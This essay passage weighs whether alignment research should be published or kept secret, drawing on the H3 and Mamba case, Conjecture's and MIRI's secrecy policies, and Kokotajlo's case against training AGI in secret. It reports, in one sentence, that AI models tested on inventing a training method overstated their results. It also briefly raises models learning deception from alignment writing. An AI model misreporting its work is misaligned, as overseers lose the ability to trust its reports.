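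RLHF probably sped up AI by making existing models attractive to customers and investors. It is much less clear that alignment researchers caused this by publishing. Still, the case shows that Gao and Chan cannot count only technical insights, because an alignment technique can bring in a lot of money even if it adds little to what a model knows.

### Induction heads and H3

Interpretability offers a more direct example. In March 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", small mechanisms inside language models that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head uses the word that followed the earlier "Mrs" to make "Dalloway" more likely. The researchers argued that these mechanisms account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

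Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, by Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues, used the finding to design a language model. Nearly all large language models were Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every word with every earlier one, so the computation needed rises steeply with the length of the text. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers gave them two artificial tasks, one based on induction heads. The models struggled to recall earlier words and to compare words across a text, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do both.

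They measured the results in perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. H3 came within 0.4 points of a Transformer, and a 125-million-parameter hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the Transformer by 1.0 point. Larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times as fast as Transformers. A year later, Dao and Albert Gu built on H3's design in Mamba, whose three-billion-parameter version matched Transformers twice its size. Companies including AI21 and Nvidia have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention.

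So at least one interpretability finding has helped capabilities researchers, and others built on the result. How much difference the finding made is uncertain. Work on state space models was well under way before anyone described induction heads, and the second artificial task, recalling pairs of items, came from older research. Without Anthropic's paper, the team might well have found the same weakness a little later.

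In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that the answer varies from case to case, depending on how much the work helps alignment compared with capabilities. They would publish most low-risk work widely and show riskier work to a few trusted people first. Chan later said that alignment work had produced few or no capabilities insights, which is hard to reconcile with H3 unless H3 is one of the few. He acknowledged that interpretability researchers may be too willing to publish, but thought the effect had been small.

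### Ideas against experiments

Gao's argument implies that AI companies have plenty of ideas but lack proof that they work. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied where past improvements came from. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. After experiments at several model sizes, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain. Most of it came from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, because the Transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computation.

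This is good evidence that one compact idea can matter more than hundreds of others. It also helps explain why such ideas are hard to recognise, since an experiment on a small model would have greatly understated the Transformer's value. A forum user with one graphics card could publish an idea as important as the Transformer without the user or most readers realising it.

Smaller ideas can spread quickly once somebody has tested them. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) uses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, as a record of which changes helped. In October 2024, a new training method called Muon cut the time by 21%, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. The following year, the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Muon came from deliberate capabilities research, and it already had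 the evidence that Gao says companies want.

Greenblatt thinks that computing power for experiments is one of the main drivers of better algorithms, and perhaps the main one. AI companies have increased both staff and computing power, but extra staff are harder to use well because some work cannot be done in parallel. If he is right, an untested idea from an alignment paper has to wait behind many others for the computing power to test it. But an idea that reduced the computing power each experiment needs would let companies test their other ideas sooner.

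Researchers can now test some of this directly, using AI systems that do research. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI released the first results of InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (David Owen and Lynette Bye, 2026). InnovationEval tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that it has never seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has an AI teach itself from its previous mistakes. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results.

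The models could run plenty of experiments and still lacked the idea, which seems to favour Leake, but they may have lacked judgement too. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. An agent that cannot tell a good result from a bad one could fail Epoch's test even if it thought of the right method.

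Epoch also tested two newer models that already knew of the method from their training. According to Owen's full report, they did better but did not fully solve the task. The improvement may not be due to the idea alone, because the newer models were also more capable in general and might have done better without having heard of it. To separate the two effects, Epoch would have to give the same model the task twice, once with a description of the method and once without. A third run, with the description placed among several plausible methods that don't work, would show how much of the benefit comes from having the idea and how much from knowing that it is the right one.

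## Rules for sharing within a circle, and whether secrets keep

Leake would keep nearly every AI idea private, and Gao thinks few of them matter. Other researchers have looked for a middle position, with the amount of secrecy depending on the idea. In July 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mostly on theory, described three levels of privacy. He said he did not much trust his own judgement on security and asked readers to argue with him, and they did.

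### Three levels of privacy

Wentworth thinks a researcher can usually publish and rely on nobody caring. The median paper gets almost no citations except from its own authors, and almost nobody tries to use it. The people who build AI systems are right to ignore most theory, because turning a theoretical idea into working software takes months, often needs further insights and usually fails. He would treat most alignment theory this way, even when it has some bearing on capabilities.

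Obscurity ends when somebody produces a flashy demo, because practitioners can then see that the idea works. It also ends when the researcher becomes well known outside alignment, because people will read a famous person's untested ideas. Either event can send readers back to old posts. A researcher who relies on obscurity therefore has to avoid attracting interest for years, which is hard for anyone who hopes to influence a field.

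Work that could directly advance capabilities soon needs more protection. Even a few readers are too many, because one of them may build a demo. Wentworth advises keeping such work private, possibly telling nobody at all. He would still not worry about an intelligence agency reading his files, since spies don't publish what they steal. Guarding against spies makes sense only if an adversary is likely to be looking and would gain a great deal from the idea without months of further work. He hopes such cases will be rare. He also expects most secrecy to be temporary, lasting until a small experiment shows whether the idea is useful, although Chan would count that experiment as capabilities research.

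Steven Byrnes objected that the readers who matter most don't follow fashion. He compared AI to a race to build the fastest man-made object, in which the newspapers follow two rival train builders while someone else tries to build the first rocket. The rocket builder needs better heat-resistant tiles and will search the obscure literature on tiles whether or not there is a demo. Wentworth was basically convinced. There is so little technical work on abstraction, his own subject, that anyone looking for it could easily find his. Byrnes's ideal is to work out the whole path to AGI, tell nobody, and then withhold exactly the ideas on it, though he admitted the first step is hard.

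Another commenter pointed out that an AI system has time to read everything anyone has posted, and thought this was mostly good. Alignment writing might make models better at alignment research, though it might also help them deceive people. Wentworth replied that a system capable of taking over the world could come up with the ideas itself. That may be true of a very powerful future system, but weaker systems could still use published ideas to speed up research. During training, the newer models in Epoch's experiment had already learned the method they were supposed to invent. A research agent could learn the ideas in an obscure post the same way, although a model is less likely to retain something that appeared only once in its training data.

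A third critic argued that the plan defeats itself, because if nobody cares about a piece of alignment work, the people who build AGI won't use it and it won't attract talented newcomers to the field. Wentworth answered that people who know what to look for will find the work anyway. But Byrnes's rocket builder also knows what to look for, so obscurity keeps out casual readers and does little to separate careful experts from reckless ones.

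Silence can also reveal an idea. American and British physicists stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that the papers had stopped and cited this in a wartime letter urging Stalin to build an atomic bomb, though it is not clear that Stalin read it. A well-known AI researcher who suddenly stopped posting on one subject might send a similar signal.

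### Keeping other people's secrets

Wentworth was writing for people with ideas of their own. Thane Ruthenis's *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* (December 2023) proposed a rule for the people they confide in. A commenter later stated it most clearly: if someone who thinks X is exfohazardous tells you X, and you would not otherwise have known X before time t, you must not tell anyone X before t.

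For example, suppose that on 1 March Ana tells Ben about a change to the training procedure that she thinks would dangerously cut the cost of building AI. Ben thinks the idea is hopeless and wants to write a post explaining why, but the rule does not allow it. He may discuss the idea from September if his own experiments would have led him to it by then, or from June if somebody publishes it that month in a journal he always reads. If he had already written it in his notebook in February, Ana's warning does not bind him.

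Ruthenis wanted the rule to work among people who disagree about which ideas are dangerous. Alignment researchers have very different views of how AI becomes dangerous, and whichever view is nearest the truth probably looks wrong to most of them. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless on their own view, either the truly dangerous ideas leak or people confide only in those who already agree with them. Under the rule, Ana can tell Ben her idea without first convincing him of her view, because telling him will not make him spread the idea any sooner. The rule exempts things Ben would have known anyway. Without that exception, Ruthenis points out, a stranger could declare that birds are an exfohazard and you could never mention birds again.

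The rule's original wording misled at least one reader. Suppose Ana is happy for Ben to discuss her research, but Carl, who has nothing to do with it, thinks it is exfohazardous. The reader thought the rule let Carl silence Ben, and called this a terrible policy. Leake replied that only the views of the person who told Ben matter, and Ruthenis confirmed this. Another commenter said people should treat any secret this way. Ruthenis mostly agreed but thought exfohazards needed a separate reminder. Listeners may feel entitled to repeat a supposedly dangerous idea if they think it is harmless, whereas a personal secret plainly belongs to someone.

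Estimating t is difficult because Ben has to guess when he would have thought of something he has already heard, and ideas seem more obvious once explained. Ruthenis also warned that a listener might drift towards the idea in later research, rediscover it and sincerely believe the discovery was independent. The rule does not stop Ben from using the idea himself to build a more capable system.

### Conjecture's policy and its arithmetic

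Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out rules for a whole company. It covers only information that could bring AGI sooner, such as code, techniques or theories that make training faster. Staff must also hide the company's use of, or interest in, any published technique for faster training, because revealing it would draw attention to the technique.

The policy sorts projects into three kinds:

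- **Secret:** only people on a written list may know about the project.
- **Private:** members of certain groups may know, for example everyone at Conjecture and Redwood Research.
- **Public:** anyone may know.

Each secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more widely. Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, acts as coordinator and has access to every project. Anyone may ask him to make a new project secret, and he has to justify a refusal. To add a person to a secret project, a member consults the project leader and gives everyone on the list a chance to object. Leahy has the final say. Staff should share secrets in speech rather than in writing where possible. Anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders, loses their job.

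A secret project becomes private only if all its members and Leahy agree. A private project becomes public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. The company was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the outsiders. Anyone who wants to make an existing project secret has to make the case to the project leader or Leahy, and everyone who already knows about the project goes on the list. The policy advises against trying to hide public information unless it is particularly sensitive, because the attempt may attract attention.

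Conjecture limits access because large groups are bad at keeping secrets. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, all of them keep it with probability pⁿ. Conjecture calculated this for 30 people, and the figures for five come from the same formula.

| Chance that each person keeps the secret | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
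| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

Cutting the circle from 30 people to five helps about as much as raising each person's chance of keeping the secret from 95% to 99%. The risk of a leak also grows over time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret in any given year, 30 people have only about a 5% chance of keeping it for ten years. These percentages are illustrative, and the calculations assume that lapses are independent. In practice, colleagues share habits and computers, so their lapses tend to come together, which makes it somewhat more likely that nobody lapses.

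The formula also applies to getting permission to release a secret. One commenter noticed that this gets harder as more people know the secret, because all of them have to agree. If each member has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a group of five will be unanimous 59% of the time and a group of 30 only 4% of the time.

Another reader expected the policy to slow research down. The reader imagined a project finishing two months later than it could have because the coordinator was too busy to approve sharing it with three colleagues, each of whom sped it up a great deal once they saw it. The remedy would be to require the coordinator to answer requests quickly. A later critic complained that the policy explains how to handle a dangerous idea but, apart from five examples, gives little help in recognising one.

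Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter, and a reader asked for a public report after six months. The company does not seem to have published one, so outsiders don't know whether the policy prevented any leaks or how much work it delayed. A later version on its website, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), replaces the names of Leahy's deputies with job titles and drops the list of possible outside reviewers, but still requires outside approval.

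### What happened at MIRI

MIRI's *2018 Update* introduced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit. MIRI's researchers were trying to become less confused about what an alignable AI would look like, and they could not predict what else their answers might be used for.

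The announcement compares alignment insights to two areas of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large the error could be. It never makes a computer faster, and MIRI would want to spread an alignment insight of that kind as widely as possible. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. An alignment insight like that could open new routes to capabilities five or ten years later, and nobody would know in advance which kind they had found.

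MIRI also had a psychological reason for secrecy. Its researchers reported avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Gao had described the same fear as a drawback of secrecy, but MIRI concluded that a promise of secrecy would relieve it. The two views are compatible if researchers have colleagues with whom they can discuss the secrets. People who follow Leake's advice alone would have no such colleagues. MIRI acknowledged that its policy would make it harder to work with outsiders, which it called a real drawback.

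Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the way MIRI had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. This is weak evidence against secrecy, since ambitious research often fails when it is done openly too. But outsiders could not examine the work and learn from the failure. A sceptic in another discussion of MIRI noted that an organisation might also publish nothing because it has nothing publishable, or because its members enjoy believing that they have exciting secrets.

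Thomas Kwa, who worked on a small MIRI team from September 2022 to September 2023, gave the most direct criticism from inside. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a dialogue on LessWrong, he said, "I think we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). Soares, who loosely mentored the team, kept most of his detailed ideas from it because they were close to capabilities insights. As Kwa understood it, the fear was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a way of thinking that was useful for both alignment and capabilities, and that it might spread through the field to OpenAI if the team talked to other alignment researchers. Kwa thought there was too little evidence for this.

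Team members could share their own ideas freely, but they needed Soares's approval to share his outside the team. Because the purpose of the project was to absorb how Soares thought, they could not easily separate his ideas from their own. Before sharing anything, they would have needed a long conversation about which insights were whose, and Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. When they eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, he found so many problems with the project that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner.

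That is a concrete example of the downsides secrecy can have, but it comes from one member of one team. Kwa blamed the disappointing results mainly on inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication. His teammate Jeremy Gillen found the security requirements basically reasonable and said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Kwa would have preferred to work openly until the team had impressive results and then go private. This would have brought criticism early, when it was most useful, but it carried the risk Wentworth had described, that impressive results prompt people to go back to the earlier work.

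Researchers scattered across the world can't talk in a closed room as MIRI's staff could, so commenters on Leake's post proposed private forums for them. One design would let trusted members open a post only after declaring that they were going to read it, and would alert administrators if an account opened too many. Another would encrypt each post for a chosen list of readers, so that the server never held readable text. Critics replied that readers can take screenshots and that people lose their encryption keys. One commenter worried more generally that a community large enough to compete with AI companies will attract spies, while one divided into cells small enough to keep them out may lack the intellectual life it needs to solve alignment.

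### AI companies as the circle

AI companies now keep far larger secrets than any forum could. Anthropic based a recent decision on reasoning similar to that behind the forum term "exfohazard."

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

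METR's role resembles that of the trusted third party Chan suggested to Leake, and it partly answers Jessica Taylor's complaint that outsiders cannot check the reasons for secrecy. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing evidence is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason for more people to see it.

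The case for secrecy would be clearer if a company's AI found a weakness in cryptography, the mathematics that protects online messages and payments. A practical attack would harm everyone who relies on the broken method, even if fears about AI are unfounded. But engineers can't replace the method until they know about the weakness, and someone else may find it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about a much larger secret, the development of AGI itself. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it. He expected them to wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash and competitors racing harder. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest systems were aligned, and a similarly small group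 of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system that the people in charge believe is aligned. If it did turn out to be aligned, those few people might have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Kokotajlo used to think openness would make the race between developers worse. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he reports that security experts at major AI companies assume China has probably penetrated them already and could take anything it really wanted. This account is second-hand, but if it is true, the companies' secrecy works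 better against outside safety researchers and smaller competitors than against China, the rival they most fear.

Under Kokotajlo's compromise, companies would report what their best internal systems can do, publish their case that those systems are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access. They would still keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, away from terrorists. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, in return for ten to a thousand times as much brainpower examining the systems and the case for their safety. He mostly wants companies to publish what a system does, whereas Leake mainly wanted to hide how to build one. The distinction is useful but doesn't always hold. METR was trying to tell the public how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and Anthropic judged that much of the best evidence could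 also speed up its competitors.
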